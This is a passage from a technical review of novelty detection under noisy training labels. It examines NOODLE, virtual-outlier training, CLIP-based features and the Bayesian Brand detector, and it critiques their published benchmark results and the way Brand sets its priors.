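After training, NOODLE stores the projected features of the training images, again scaled to length one, and scores each test image against them by nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis distance. The test features keep their residual, which helps detection. If all the stored vectors lie in one subspace and a test vector of length one has a residual of length $r$, its squared distance to any of them is at least $2-2\sqrt{1-r^2}$. At $r=0.6$, the nearest stored vector is at least 0.63 away, however well the rest of the test vector matches a known class.

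The penalty does not use the labels, which limits which errors it can correct. If the network has memorised a truck as an automobile and placed it in the middle of the automobile cluster, the truck has no residual and so incurs no penalty. Only the corrected loss can discourage that error.

### Results with uniform noise

Al Azad and Ibrahim trained a DenseNet-101 image network on CIFAR-10 with uniform label noise and tested it on six collections of unfamiliar images, including house numbers, clothing, textures and places. The table gives the average FPR95. All the noise-resistant baselines use the nearest-neighbour score. "Learned matrix" is forward correction with a transition matrix learned during training, and VolMinNet also keeps the matrix's volume small.

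| Training | 10% noise | 30% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, Mahalanobis score | 54.9% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| No correction, nearest-neighbour score | 33.8% | 36.4% | 49.7% |
| Co-teaching | 75.8% | 82.0% | 83.7% |
| DivideMix | 56.2% | 38.2% | 38.8% |
| SCE | 20.7% | 39.0% | 45.2% |
| GCE | 20.2% | 30.8% | 39.9% |
| VolMinNet | 16.6% | 27.8% | 34.0% |
| Learned matrix | 18.5% | 23.9% | 31.4% |
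| NOODLE | 13.3% | 19.6% | 27.3% |

NOODLE had the lowest average FPR95 at every noise rate, but loss correction alone achieved most of the improvement. At 50% noise, loss correction with the learned matrix lowered FPR95 from 49.7% to 31.4%, and NOODLE lowered it by another four points. At the two lower rates, the learned matrix accounted for about three-quarters of the total gain.

NOODLE was already better on clean labels, with an FPR95 of 14.4% compared with 21.1% for plain nearest neighbours, so resistance to noise explains only part of its advantage. Going from clean labels to 50% noise raised FPR95 by 13 points for NOODLE and 29 points for nearest neighbours, so NOODLE reduced the damage by more than half. It also scored slightly better with 10% noise than with none, which suggests that differences of about a point are due to chance.

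The average also obscures a weak result on photographs of places. With clean labels, NOODLE accepted 48.0% of them and plain nearest neighbours accepted 49.6%. None of the six collections was chosen to resemble CIFAR-10 closely, so these tests provide little evidence about new classes that look like known ones.

### Results with human labels

The results for loss correction were less favourable when the label errors were made by people. The next table gives average FPR95 for the human labels of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N and for Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs with five pairs of easily confused species. Peng and colleagues put the error rate of Animal-10N at about 8%.

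| Training labels | Nearest neighbours, no correction | Learned matrix | VolMinNet | GCE | SCE | NOODLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 24.0% | 21.2% | 23.4% | 19.4% | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, random 1 | 35.5% | 24.7% | 22.9% | 23.5% | 22.9% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 32.5% | 36.3% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 34.5% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-100N, fine | 43.2% | 49.5% | 56.7% | 68.5% | 46.1% | 36.5% |
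| Animal-10N | 70.4% | 33.5% | 29.3% | 36.6% | 32.0% | 25.3% |

On the two noisiest sets, with about 40% wrong labels, all four corrections did worse than no correction. One possible reason is that a single transition matrix treats errors as depending only on the class, while human errors also depend on the image. The CIFAR-100N results are the best evidence that repairing predictions need not repair features. The learned matrix raised accuracy from 52.5% to 59.1% and VolMinNet raised it to 60.1%, but both corrected networks accepted more unfamiliar images than the uncorrected one.

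The feature penalty helped more here than under uniform noise. On the "worst" labels, the learned matrix alone had worsened FPR95 by four points, to 36.3%, and adding the penalty reduced it to 27.9%.

NOODLE's large lead over plain nearest neighbours on Animal-10N is less impressive than it looks, because SNN, another nearest-neighbour method, had an FPR95 of 31.4% there with ordinary cross-entropy training. The 70.4% for plain nearest neighbours therefore reflects a poor choice of score more than the effect of 8% label noise.

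### Doubts about the comparison

Several baselines probably performed worse than they could have. CIDER and SSD+ learn features by *contrastive* training, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes others apart. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, their classifiers were 94% accurate, but FPR95 was 98.0% for CIDER and 99.1% for SSD+, and both AUROCs were just under 50%. A network that separates the known classes this well should be better at detecting pictures of house numbers and clothing. The two methods' scores also barely changed between 10% and 50% noise. Al Azad and Ibrahim had replaced the network these methods normally use, and they acknowledge that both may need more tuning. We therefore can't use these comparisons to judge contrastive training under label noise.

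Similarly, DivideMix reached only 81.2% accuracy with clean CIFAR-10 labels, although Mao and colleagues report 94.6% for it on a different network with half the labels wrong. The high FPR95 figures for sample selection may therefore reflect poor training.

The averages in the main results and the supplement also disagree. For SCE on the "worst" labels, the FPR95 is 34.5% in the main results but 25.6% in the supplement, which would beat NOODLE's 27.9%. The supplement may contain a copying error, since its SCE entries for two of the collections are almost identical and a value near 66% for one of them would reconcile the averages. The gap is larger for the Mahalanobis score, whose FPR95 with clean labels is 47.2% in the main results and 19.0% in the supplement, where it is slightly better than nearest neighbours. The supplement also lists the same six Mahalanobis figures for two different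 sets of noisy labels. The steady 55% under uniform noise is therefore weak evidence against Mahalanobis detectors.

Finally, NOODLE is a family of methods, and the main tables show whichever member did best. On CIFAR-10N that was the learned matrix with nearest neighbours, and on CIFAR-100N it was SCE with a Mahalanobis score. A user without examples of the new classes could not choose a method this way. The ablations partly weaken this objection, because the feature penalty generally helped across the losses and scores Al Azad and Ibrahim tried.

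### Training with invented outliers

Three papers from 2026, by overlapping groups of authors, present methods meant to keep the feature space between classes empty. The methods use only images whose labels a sample-selection method has classed as reliable. They then generate *virtual outliers*, artificial points away from the class centres, and train the network to treat these differently from real images.

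The papers differ mainly in where they place the points. GAMR draws a box around the trusted features, picks random points inside it and keeps those that are far from every class centre. It then trains the network to give these points high energy scores and the trusted images low ones. *HamBR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts each point midway between two class centres and lets it drift, with friction and random jolts, towards regions where training images are sparse. The new class in the earlier two-dimensional example sat in such a gap. Mao and colleagues call their version virtual margin regularisation (VMR) and add it to PSSCL, an existing sample-selection method.

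With VMR, the AUROC for images clearly different from the training data rose from 92.3% to 95.9% on CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise, and from 84.0% to 93.7% with the "worst" human labels. Accuracy also rose slightly. Mao and colleagues report less consistent gains for images that resemble the training data, which are harder to detect.

These numbers need independent confirmation. The FPR95 figures for HamBR at four noise settings (18.3%, 19.6%, 26.3% and 22.3%) are identical to those Mao and colleagues give for PSSCL with VMR. GAMR's results at 20% and 50% noise almost exactly match those the other two papers give for PSSCL without virtual outliers. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, five of six methods also have the same AUROC on two different sets of human labels, although their accuracies differ. So it is unclear which method produced which result.

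### Features that never saw the noisy labels

Another option is to use features from a model trained on other data. CLIP, a vision-language model, learned from pairs of images and captions to give matching images and texts similar features. It can classify an image *zero-shot*, without labelled examples, by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". Alternatively, a *linear probe* keeps CLIP's image features fixed and trains only a final layer on the labels.

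Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, compared both with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 that they retrained in full. They also averaged the class probabilities of all three models. The table gives results for clean CIFAR-100 labels and for the CIFAR-100N labels, 40% of which are wrong. The novelty score is softmax confidence. The unfamiliar images come from CIFAR-10, which resembles CIFAR-100, and from a collection of house numbers.

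| Model | Labels | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 83.3% | 83.2% | 81.3% |
| | Noisy | 62.2% | 71.6% | 81.4% |
| Linear probe on CLIP | Clean | 80.0% | 79.9% | 93.3% |
| | Noisy | 71.2% | 74.6% | 92.8% |
| Zero-shot CLIP | None | 66.5% | 74.0% | 82.2% |
| Average of all three | Clean | 86.2% | 84.3% | 93.8% |
| | Noisy | 74.6% | 78.0% | 92.5% |

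On the similar images, label noise lowered the fully retrained network's AUROC by 11.6 points and the linear probe's by 5.3. Supporters of noise-resistant features would predict the probe's smaller drop, though CLIP also differs from ResNet-18 in its design and original training data. The probe's drop must come from its final layer, since the noisy labels could not change the features. On the house numbers, noise made almost no difference to either model, so a benchmark of only very different images could have missed the damage.

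Features borrowed from a pretrained model work only on subjects that model has learned well. With clean labels, zero-shot CLIP had an AUROC of 72.5% for detecting unfamiliar kinds of satellite image, compared with 94.9% for ResNet-18. On close-up textures, CLIP had an AUROC of 59.6%, compared with 71.5% for ResNet-18.

*Prompt learning* is a middle ground between a fixed model and full retraining. It adjusts the text prompts given to CLIP but, as *TecoPrompt* (2026) describes it, leaves the main network frozen. Few such methods combine novelty detection with protection against wrong labels. *Noise-aware few-shot learning through bi-directional multi-view prompt alignment* (2026) points out that earlier prompt methods, including one designed for OOD detection, do not deal with noisy labels. DETA++, from *Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises* (2025), is an exception. It learns prompts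 from a few possibly corrupted examples per class and is tested on unfamiliar images.

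## Do robust priors keep known classes out of the novelty component?

When the features are fixed, as they are for laboratory measurements or a frozen network, a detector can combine robust estimation with a model of the test data. Denti and colleagues do this with Brand (Bayesian Robust Adaptive Novelty Detector), which uses robust estimates as priors for the known classes and assigns the remaining test units to a flexible novelty component. Bad estimates can let that component absorb a known class, which the robust first stage is meant to prevent. This worked almost perfectly in the main simulation that tested it, but it is much less certain that the result holds for other data.

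### Stage one: robust estimates from the training set

Brand applies the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) to the units with each label, which gives a mean $\hat\mu_j$ and a scatter $\hat\Sigma_j$ for each known class $j$. If a class has too few units for the number of features, Brand uses the regularised version, the MRCD.

The second stage fits only the test set. The training measurements affect it only through these estimates, so a mislabelled unit that the MCD leaves out has no further effect.

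### Stage two: known classes plus a Dirichlet process

Brand models each test unit $y_m$ as a draw from

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\pi_j\,\phi(y_m\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j)+\pi_0\sum_{h=1}^{\infty}\omega_h\,\phi(y_m\mid\mu_h^{\text{new}},\Sigma_h^{\text{new}}).$$

The first sum covers the $J$ known classes. Their means and scatters have priors centred on the robust estimates, and a precision $\lambda$ gives the estimated mean the weight of $\lambda$ observations. The second sum is the novelty component, which has infinitely many Gaussian clusters with vague priors.

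The class shares $\pi_j$ have a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution for proportions that add up to one. Its parameters for the known classes are their shares of the training set, and the parameter for novelty is usually small. Together, the parameters carry little more weight than one test unit, so the test data almost entirely determine how much novelty the model finds.

A *Dirichlet process* sets the cluster weights $\omega_h$ as if by dividing a stick of length one. The first cluster gets a random fraction of the stick, the second gets a random fraction of what remains, and so on. Each fraction averages $1/(1+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the concentration parameter. At $\gamma=1$ the expected weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so a few clusters hold most of the weight.

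*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) describes the same kind of process one unit at a time. A unit joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's size times the density the cluster predicts at that unit. It starts a new cluster with probability proportional to the concentration parameter $\gamma$ times the density under the vague prior. Suppose one cluster holds 99 units and $\gamma=1$. Before anyone looks at its measurements, the next unit has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a new cluster. If the unit lies far from the existing cluster, the density that cluster predicts there is close to zero, and the unit is more likely to start a new cluster than to join the existing one.

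The user therefore doesn't have to choose the number of new classes, or fit the model once for each possible number, as with RAEDDA. Under the process with $\gamma=1$, the prior expected number of clusters is about six among 300 novel units and between seven and eight among 1,000.

### Reading the posterior probability of novelty

No formula gives the posterior distribution directly, so Brand draws samples from it. After choosing starting values, it repeats these steps:

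1. Redraw the class shares and cluster weights, given how many test units each class and cluster currently holds.
2. Redraw the mean and scatter of each known class, combining its prior with the test units currently assigned to it.
3. Do the same for the novelty clusters, with their vague prior.
4. Reassign each test unit at random, with probabilities proportional to the share of each class or cluster times its density at that unit.

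A random cut-off limits each round to finitely many clusters, but always leaves at least one novelty cluster available. In the simulation below, Denti and colleagues ran 40,000 rounds and discarded the first 20,000. A unit's posterior probability of novelty is the fraction of the remaining rounds in which it belonged to the novelty component. For example, a unit assigned to that component in 15,000 of the 20,000 rounds has a probability of 75%.

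The individual novelty clusters are harder to interpret because their numbering is arbitrary. The same group of units may be cluster 1 in one round and cluster 3 in the next. Brand therefore computes how often each pair of units shares a cluster, then uses the grouping that best matches those frequencies.

Cluster size then separates new classes from stray outliers. Denti and colleagues suggest treating a cluster as outliers if it holds no more than about 1% of the units judged novel, or three units out of 300. They say an expert should still check any apparent new class.

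### The simulation

The training set had 1,000 units in three classes, with two features per unit. Classes 2 and 3 were round clusters at (4, 4) and (−4, −4), and class 1 was a narrow diagonal cluster at (−5, 5). The test set added four new classes. Class 4 lay at (0, 0), midway between classes 2 and 3. Classes 5 and 6 shared a centre and crossed in an X shape, and class 7 was a tiny, compact group far from the rest.

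Denti and colleagues either left the training labels clean or added 12% label noise between classes 2 and 3. They also varied the amount of novelty, using test sets with either 650 known and 300 new units or 850 known and 150 new units. They generated 100 datasets for each combination.

They ran Brand with the MCD keeping either all units or 75% of them, and with a precision of 10 or 1,000. They compared it with the inductive versions of AMDA, which doesn't trim, and RAEDDA, which trimmed 12% of the training set and 5% of the test set. The table gives averages for the test set with 300 new units. "Precision of novelty" is the share of units called new that really were new.

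| Method | Accuracy on known classes, clean | Same, noisy | Precision of novelty, clean | Same, noisy | Adjusted Rand index, clean | Same, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMDA | 99.9% | 56.2% | 99.8% | 51.9% | 0.932 | 0.814 |
| RAEDDA | 96.6% | 99.6% | 93.4% | 99.2% | 0.885 | 0.924 |
| Brand, all units, $\lambda=1{,}000$ | 99.8% | 30.9% | 99.7% | 40.0% | 0.930 | 0.931 |
| Brand, all units, $\lambda=10$ | 99.5% | 46.5% | 99.2% | 48.1% | 0.927 | 0.931 |
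| Brand, 75% of units, $\lambda=1{,}000$ | 99.0% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 0.928 | 0.930 |
| Brand, 75% of units, $\lambda=10$ | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 0.928 | 0.927 |

Label noise barely affected Brand when trimming was used. Without trimming, accuracy on the known classes fell below 50%, and lowering the precision to 10 helped only a little.

The figures at a precision of 1,000 match what would happen if the novelty component absorbed classes 2 and 3 completely. If only the 200 test units of class 1 kept their correct label, accuracy on the 650 known units would be 30.8%. The novelty component would then hold the 300 new units and the 450 units of classes 2 and 3, so its precision would be 40.0%. With 150 new units, the same calculation gives 41.2% and 23.1%, and Brand scored 41.3% and 23.0%. These results barely varied between runs, so the absorption must have happened in nearly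 every run.

Denti and colleagues placed the noise to make class 4 harder to identify. But with so many known units in the novelty component, the untrimmed Brand model could only have reached a precision of 40% if it had also flagged nearly every new unit.

### The groups were found, but not which were known

The adjusted Rand index hardly changed because it compares groupings and ignores their names. If a model sorts every unit into the right group but calls every known class "new", the index is still 1. The untrimmed Brand built new clusters where classes 2 and 3 were, so the groups stayed intact and the index alone would not have revealed the error.

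Even the successful runs scored 0.93 instead of 1 because of classes 5 and 6. A method that merged these two classes and got everything else right would have an index of 0.931 with 300 new units and 0.987 with 150. Brand's scores were within about 0.004 of these values in every setting, noisy or clean.

The published results don't include the share of new units that each method caught, but the index also partly makes up for this. If the trimmed Brand had put class 4 into class 2 or 3, its index would have been about 0.8. It was 0.93, so the trimmed Brand must have kept class 4 separate.

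### Absorption as a warning sign

Denti and colleagues point out that absorption, though undesirable, may raise suspicion that the training set is contaminated. In the simulation it would be easy to notice, because two of the three known classes would have almost no test units and the model would label 79% of the test set as new, when 32% actually was.

A known class can be empty because it is absent from the test data, so an empty class doesn't prove that the labels are bad. A better check is to count the training units inside each supposedly new cluster. In the simulation, the cluster at (4, 4) would contain more than 250 training units labelled as class 2, which is strong evidence that it is class 2, while the cluster at (0, 0) would contain essentially none. A handful of training units would be harder to interpret, because they could belong to a new class that annotators gave a known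 label.

A Mahalanobis detector trained on the same labels gives no such warning, because it simply accepts the new class as familiar.

### How much is due to the Bayesian model?

RAEDDA did as well as the trimmed Brand on the noisy data, with 99.6% accuracy on the known classes. The protection therefore came mainly from trimming, which both methods use, rather than from the Dirichlet process.

On clean data, RAEDDA slightly overestimated novelty. It still discarded 12% of the training units, and because no labels were wrong, it removed the most extreme genuine members of each class. This made the estimated classes too narrow, so RAEDDA classified about 20 of the 650 test units from known classes as new. Because the test set contained only 150 new units, these errors had a larger effect on the precision of novelty, which fell to 85.5%.

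Brand left out even more of each class, but the MCD's consistency factor corrects for this. RAEDDA's trimming level also happened to equal the planted noise rate, so the noisy comparison tested RAEDDA at its most favorable setting.

### Wheat, wine and meat

The wheat data contain seven shape measurements, taken from X-ray images, for each of 210 kernels of three varieties. Denti and colleagues trained Brand on 70 kernels from two varieties and left out the third. They set the MCD to keep 95% of the kernels and the precision to 1,000.

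| Brand's answer | Variety 1 | Variety 2 | Variety 3 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety 1 | 30 | 0 | 7 |
| Variety 2 | 2 | 35 | 0 |
| New | 3 | 0 | 28 |

Brand classified 28 of the 35 new kernels as new, along with three of the 70 known ones. It did better in a similar test on Italian wines described by 13 chemical measurements, where all 48 samples it classified as new belonged to the hidden variety, Barbera.

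The meat data are infrared spectra, which Denti and colleagues treated as curves. They described each curve by 100 coefficients, applied the MRCD to these with 25% trimming, and held the resulting class estimates fixed. Beef was the hidden class. They also turned four spectra into outliers by hand, for example by adding a spike or random noise.

| Brand's answer | Chicken | Lamb | Pork | Turkey | Beef (new) | Altered |
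|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 21 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamb | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pork | 4 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Turkey | 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| New | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 4 |

Brand detected all the beef and all the altered spectra, and labeled only two of the 94 ordinary known samples as new. It was much worse at telling turkey from chicken, whose spectra overlap.

The division within the novelty component was less clean. One cluster held all the beef and one altered spectrum, and another held the other three altered spectra and the two turkey spectra. The second cluster contained five of the 38 units judged novel (13%), enough to count as a new class under the 1% rule. With samples this small, the rule therefore can't replace an expert's judgement.

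These applications are evidence that Brand can find a new class when the labels are good. None of them deliberately added wrong labels or compared trimmed with untrimmed estimates, so they provide little evidence about whether Brand's robust priors protect the known classes from label noise.

### A second test with wrong labels

The supplement by Denti and colleagues includes one more experiment with planted label noise, on simulated curves. The test set had 50 curves from each of three known and three new classes. In the training set, they shuffled 10% of the curves between classes and added large errors at single time points to 15 curves. With 25% trimming and tight priors, Brand classified all 150 known test curves correctly and labelled all 150 new ones novel at each of three levels of measurement noise.

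This only weakly supports the two-dimensional simulation. Denti and colleagues compared trimming levels by the estimated class averages, and never ran the second stage on the untrimmed averages, so Brand might have classified the curves just as well without trimming. Their formula for a class's variance also includes every training curve with that label, so a mislabelled curve could increase the variance even if it doesn't affect the estimated average. They nevertheless say that trimming protects the variance too.

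### How far the result carries

The main simulation used a noise rate well below the trimming level. Calculation suggests that the MCD would have failed at a higher rate. If 30% of the units labelled as class 3 came from class 2 and the MCD still kept 75% of the units, at least five of every 75 kept would be mislabelled. The variance along the line between the classes would be about 7 in the kept subset and about 13 after the consistency factor, compared with a true value of 1. That is nearly as bad as the 14.5 that ordinary estimates give at 12% noise. Human annotators confuse some pairs of classes at rates close to 30%.

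The confused classes in the simulation were also far apart, which makes mislabelled units easy to trim but makes absorption severe if they aren't trimmed. The simulation therefore can't show whether robust priors are worth using when the confused classes are similar, such as trucks and automobiles.

The classes were Gaussian as well. Denti and colleagues also drew all the known classes from a distribution with heavier tails (Student's t with five degrees of freedom), without label noise. Overall performance remained good, but the novelty component took in units from the tails of the known classes, particularly with 25% trimming, and often gave a single unit its own cluster. This is expected, because trimming a heavy-tailed class with clean labels leaves more of its units beyond the usual cut-off. With two features, the share is about 8% after a trimmed fit, compared with about 4.5% after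 an ordinary fit and 2.5% for a Gaussian class.

The number of features is another limit. Brand performed well in a simulation with ten features, but the labels were clean and the class means differed by several units in six of the ten. Benedetti, Boniardi and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Inference for Semiparametric Bayesian Novelty Detection in Large Datasets*, tested a harder case with all the useful information in two features and random noise in the rest. The grouping from Brand's original sampler worsened rapidly as the number of features rose from two to ten.

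Their alternative, VBrand, replaces random sampling with an optimisation that finds a simpler approximation to the posterior distribution. It was about 100 times faster and kept its accuracy as features were added, though the original sampler did better with only two features. VBrand also found two hidden types of ground cover in satellite data with 36 features, too many for the original sampler to be practical on most laptops. Two of Brand's designers worked on this study. It does not describe any tests with deliberately added label noise.

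### Independent evidence

No outside group appears to have published a test of Brand with wrong labels. The nearest independent work tests other detectors.

Linderman and colleagues fit a Dirichlet process model to image features. They build each known class from the training images with its label and score each test image separately against a broad density for unseen classes, so a cluster of test images can't form its own component and absorb a known class. The model has no trimming step, though, so wrong labels would widen the known classes and make the model more likely to miss new ones.

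Barreto de Farias and de Castro did add label noise in their study of the conformal method BCOPS. One of their simulations had two known classes that differed in the first of ten features and a new class that stood out in the second. Unlike class 4 for Brand, the new class was not hidden between the known ones, but abstention still dropped sharply within the first 10% of noise here too. Their noise formula sometimes redraws the original label, so with two classes, 10% noise may mean as few as 5% wrong labels. This is independent evidence that a little label noise can ruin novelty detection when there is no robust first stage, but it doesn't show that robust priors would prevent the damage.

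A decisive test would use human label errors and fixed features. CIFAR-10N would suit it because some of its versions have noise rates below Brand's 25% trimming level and others have rates above it. An independent team could take features from a network trained without these labels, reduce them to 10, 50 and 200 dimensions, and leave a few classes out of the training data, including one that resembles a known class. The team would then fit Brand with trimmed estimates, untrimmed estimates and estimates from clean labels, and score all three fits on the same test images. It should report how many images from known classes were labelled new separately from how many images from new classes were labelled known, because the adjusted Rand index can miss both a swap of class names and the cause of the swap.

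If the untrimmed model absorbed known classes and the trimmed one did not, the simulation's result would hold for realistic data. If neither absorbed them, because people mostly confuse classes that lie close together, robust priors would address a rare problem. The low-dimensional part of this test needs no new software, since the public R package *Brand* handles both ordinary measurements and curves. The larger versions would probably need VBrand.

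## How much confidence should the prior carry?

Brand centres its prior for each known class on a robust training estimate, and the user decides how closely the prior keeps the class to that estimate. A tight prior preserves the estimate whether it is good or bad. With a looser prior, the test data can correct a bad estimate, but the class can also shift to fit units that don't belong to it. The best setting depends on how good the estimate is, which a user with noisy labels usually doesn't know.

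### Confidence in the mean and in the scatter

Brand uses a *normal-inverse-Wishart* prior, a standard choice for a Gaussian class whose mean and scatter are both unknown:

$$\Sigma\sim \text{IW}(\nu,\Psi),\qquad \mu\mid\Sigma\sim N\big(m,\ \Sigma/\lambda\big).$$

The precision $\lambda$ is the number of observations that the prior mean $m$ is worth. The *degrees of freedom* $\nu$ set the confidence in the scatter, and the *scale matrix* $\Psi$ sets its size. Suppose $n$ test units currently belong to the class, with mean $\bar y$ and with $S$ as the sum of $(y-\bar y)(y-\bar y)^\top$ over those units. Benedetti and colleagues give the updates:

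$$\lambda_n=\lambda+n,\qquad \nu_n=\nu+n,\qquad m_n=\frac{\lambda m+n\bar y}{\lambda+n},$$

$$\Psi_n=\Psi+S+\frac{\lambda n}{\lambda+n}(\bar y-m)(\bar y-m)^\top.$$

The last term widens the class along the line between the prior mean and the test mean whenever the two disagree.

The expected scatter under this prior is $\Psi/(\nu-p-1)$, where $p$ is the number of features. To make it equal the robust estimate $\hat\Sigma$, the user must therefore set

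$$\Psi=(\nu-p-1)\,\hat\Sigma.$$

Linderman and colleagues scale their prior this way, as do Gu, Teng and He (2026) in *DP-BOA*, a method that sorts a stream of images into known and new categories. This scaling makes the robust scatter count as $\nu-p-1$ observations. For two features and $\nu=250$, that is 247, so 200 test units carry about 45% of the weight in the scatter estimate.

The formula that Denti and colleagues print for Brand uses $\hat\Sigma$ as the scale matrix, which would make the prior far too narrow if taken literally. Their wheat data have seven features and they set $\nu$ to 250, so the expected scatter would be $\hat\Sigma/242$. Even after an update with 35 genuine kernels, the class would have only about an eighth of its true variance. Each kernel's log-likelihood would then be about 17 nats lower than under the true scatter, and the novelty component would absorb the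 class. Brand called only three of the 70 known kernels new, so its software presumably rescales the matrix. Anyone who writes their own version should check this step.

For the mean, the test data carry a share $n/(\lambda+n)$ of the weight:

| Precision λ | 20 test units | 200 test units | 2,000 test units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 200 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 17% | 67% |

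A precision of 1,000 is very firm for a class with 200 test units and much less firm for one with 2,000. For their satellite images, Benedetti and colleagues used a precision of 200 and gave the scatter the weight of 200 observations as well.

### Good and bad estimates under tight and loose priors

Consider again the two-dimensional example in which 12% wrong labels raise class A's variance along the diagonal from 1 to 14.5. Suppose the test set contains 200 genuine units of A. They can stay in A or move together into a fresh novelty cluster. The comparison depends mainly on the *marginal likelihood* of the units, which is their probability averaged over every mean and scatter that the prior allows:

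$$\log M=-\frac{np}{2}\log\pi+\log\frac{\Gamma_p(\nu_n/2)}{\Gamma_p(\nu/2)}+\frac{\nu}{2}\log|\Psi|-\frac{\nu_n}{2}\log|\Psi_n|+\frac p2\log\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_n}.$$

Here $\Gamma_p$ is the multivariate gamma function. The table gives $\log M$ for the units in A minus $\log M$ for the same units in a new cluster, using the novelty prior from the simulation by Denti and colleagues. Positive numbers favour the known class. The "good" estimate is the true mean and scatter.

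| Precision λ | Observations the scatter is worth | Good estimate | Contaminated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 247 | +14 nats | −151 nats |
| 10 | 247 | +11 nats | −137 nats |
| 1,000 | 10 | +10 nats | −94 nats |
| 10 | 10 | +7 nats | −34 nats |
| 1 | 1 | +1 nat | −1 nat |

The prior on the class shares adds a few nats in favour of the known class.

When the estimate for class A is good and confidence in it is high, A's units stay in A by a margin of 14 nats. Low confidence halves this margin, and a very loose prior almost removes it. When the estimate is contaminated, high confidence makes it almost certain that a novelty cluster will absorb A's units. Lower confidence shrinks A's deficit but never gives A a clear advantage, because a known class with a very vague prior describes the data no better than a new novelty cluster does.

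The quality of the estimate matters more than the confidence setting. At the tightest setting, switching from the contaminated estimate to the good one gains 165 nats. Loosening the prior on the contaminated estimate instead recovers at most 150 nats and gives up the protection a prior is meant to provide.

### Why a lower precision brought little relief

In the main simulation, lowering the prior precision of the untrimmed Brand from 1,000 to 10 produced what Denti and colleagues call a feeble improvement. Accuracy on the known classes rose from 30.9% to 46.5%, or from 41.3% to 50.4% when there were fewer new units.

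The precision controls only the mean, but the worst damage is to the scatter. Suppose all 200 genuine units stay in A and the scatter counts as 247 observations, as it would with the $\nu$ from the wheat test (Denti and colleagues don't give $\nu$ for the simulation). At a precision of 10, the update moves the mean of A to within 0.06 of its true position, but the variance along the diagonal falls only from 14.5 to 8.5, so the class is still far too wide. At a precision of 1,000, the variance is 9.2. To bring the variance down to 1.7, the user must also make the scatter count as only about 10 observations.

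At a precision of 10, accuracy also varied by 21 to 22 percentage points across the simulated datasets, which the averages don't show. At 1,000, it barely varied. At the lower precision, Brand probably recovered one or both of the contaminated classes in some runs and neither in the rest.

With trimmed estimates, accuracy stayed at 99% or higher at both precisions.

### Units that leave a class can't correct it

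In the update formulas, $n$ counts only the test units currently assigned to the known class, so units in the novelty component have no influence on that class, even if they really belong to it. At a precision of 10, the test data carry 95% of the weight on the mean when class A has 200 units, 50% when it has 10 and none when it is empty. An empty class returns to its contaminated training estimate, so its units are even less likely to be reassigned to it.

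A rough calculation shows how fast a class can empty. Suppose $n_A$ genuine units are in A and $n_0$ are in a novelty cluster at the same place, and that a typical unit has $r$ times the density under the novelty cluster. Brand reassigns each unit with probability proportional to share times density, and the shares roughly follow the counts. After one round of sampling, then,

$$\frac{n_0}{n_A}\;\longrightarrow\; r\,\frac{n_0}{n_A}.$$

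At a precision of 10 and a scatter equivalent to 247 observations, $r$ is about 1.9 even when A has all its units. If a novelty cluster gained 10 of the 200 units, it would hold half of the 200 after about five rounds. As A loses units, its estimate moves back towards the contaminated one and $r$ rises towards 2.5, which speeds up the process.

If the prior gives the mean and scatter the weight of only 10 observations each, $r$ is about 1.07 while A is full. Growth is so slow that chance can reverse it, and a run that starts with the units in A may keep them there for a long time. The fresh cluster still has a 34-nat advantage in the table, so a run that starts with the units in the novelty component would probably leave them there. At loose settings, the answer may depend on where the sampler starts.

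The variational version of Brand has a softer form of the same feedback because it assigns units fractionally. A unit with a 90% probability of novelty contributes a tenth of an observation to the known classes.

*Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for Open-World Intent Discovery Under an evolving Label Space* (2026) avoids this competition in a system that detects new kinds of user request. The system fits a reference mixture to trusted examples of the known kinds. Only the inputs that this mixture explains poorly go to a second mixture, which searches them for dense groups. A novelty cluster therefore can't take over a known class merely by fitting it a little better. But the design depends on the trusted examples being clean. With the contaminated estimates of A and B, the reference would explain the new class at the midpoint well, so that class would never reach the second mixture.

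### The cost of a loose prior on a good estimate

The simulated curves of Denti and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against loose priors. With trimmed estimates and tight priors, Brand sorted all 300 test curves correctly into known and new. Denti and colleagues then kept the same estimates but loosened the priors on the average curve and the noise of each known class.

With the prior variance of each average curve raised from 0.01 to 1 and a looser noise prior, Brand put all 150 known curves in the novelty component at every noise level. At the two lower noise levels, it also assigned all 50 curves of one new class to a known class, which had become so flexible that its label could end up on the wrong group.

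This shows that a loose prior can cause absorption without any fault in the estimates. We can't tell from this result how loose a prior must be to do this, because Denti and colleagues tried only one loose setting and changed the priors on the average and the noise together.

Like transductive fitting, a loose prior also makes it easier for a known class to spread over a new one nearby. In the earlier example, 100 test units come from a known class and 30 from a new class three standard deviations away. Suppose the known class absorbs all 130 units. If the prior on its mean and the prior on its scatter are each worth 10 observations, its mean moves by 0.64 and its variance in that direction rises from 1 to 2.5, so the centre of the new class appears only 1.5 standard deviations away. If the priors are instead worth 1,000 observations for the mean and 247 for the scatter, the centre appears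 2.2 away. That is still inside the usual cut-off, but the tighter prior also makes the merger less likely, because it increases the advantage of a separate component by about 34 nats.

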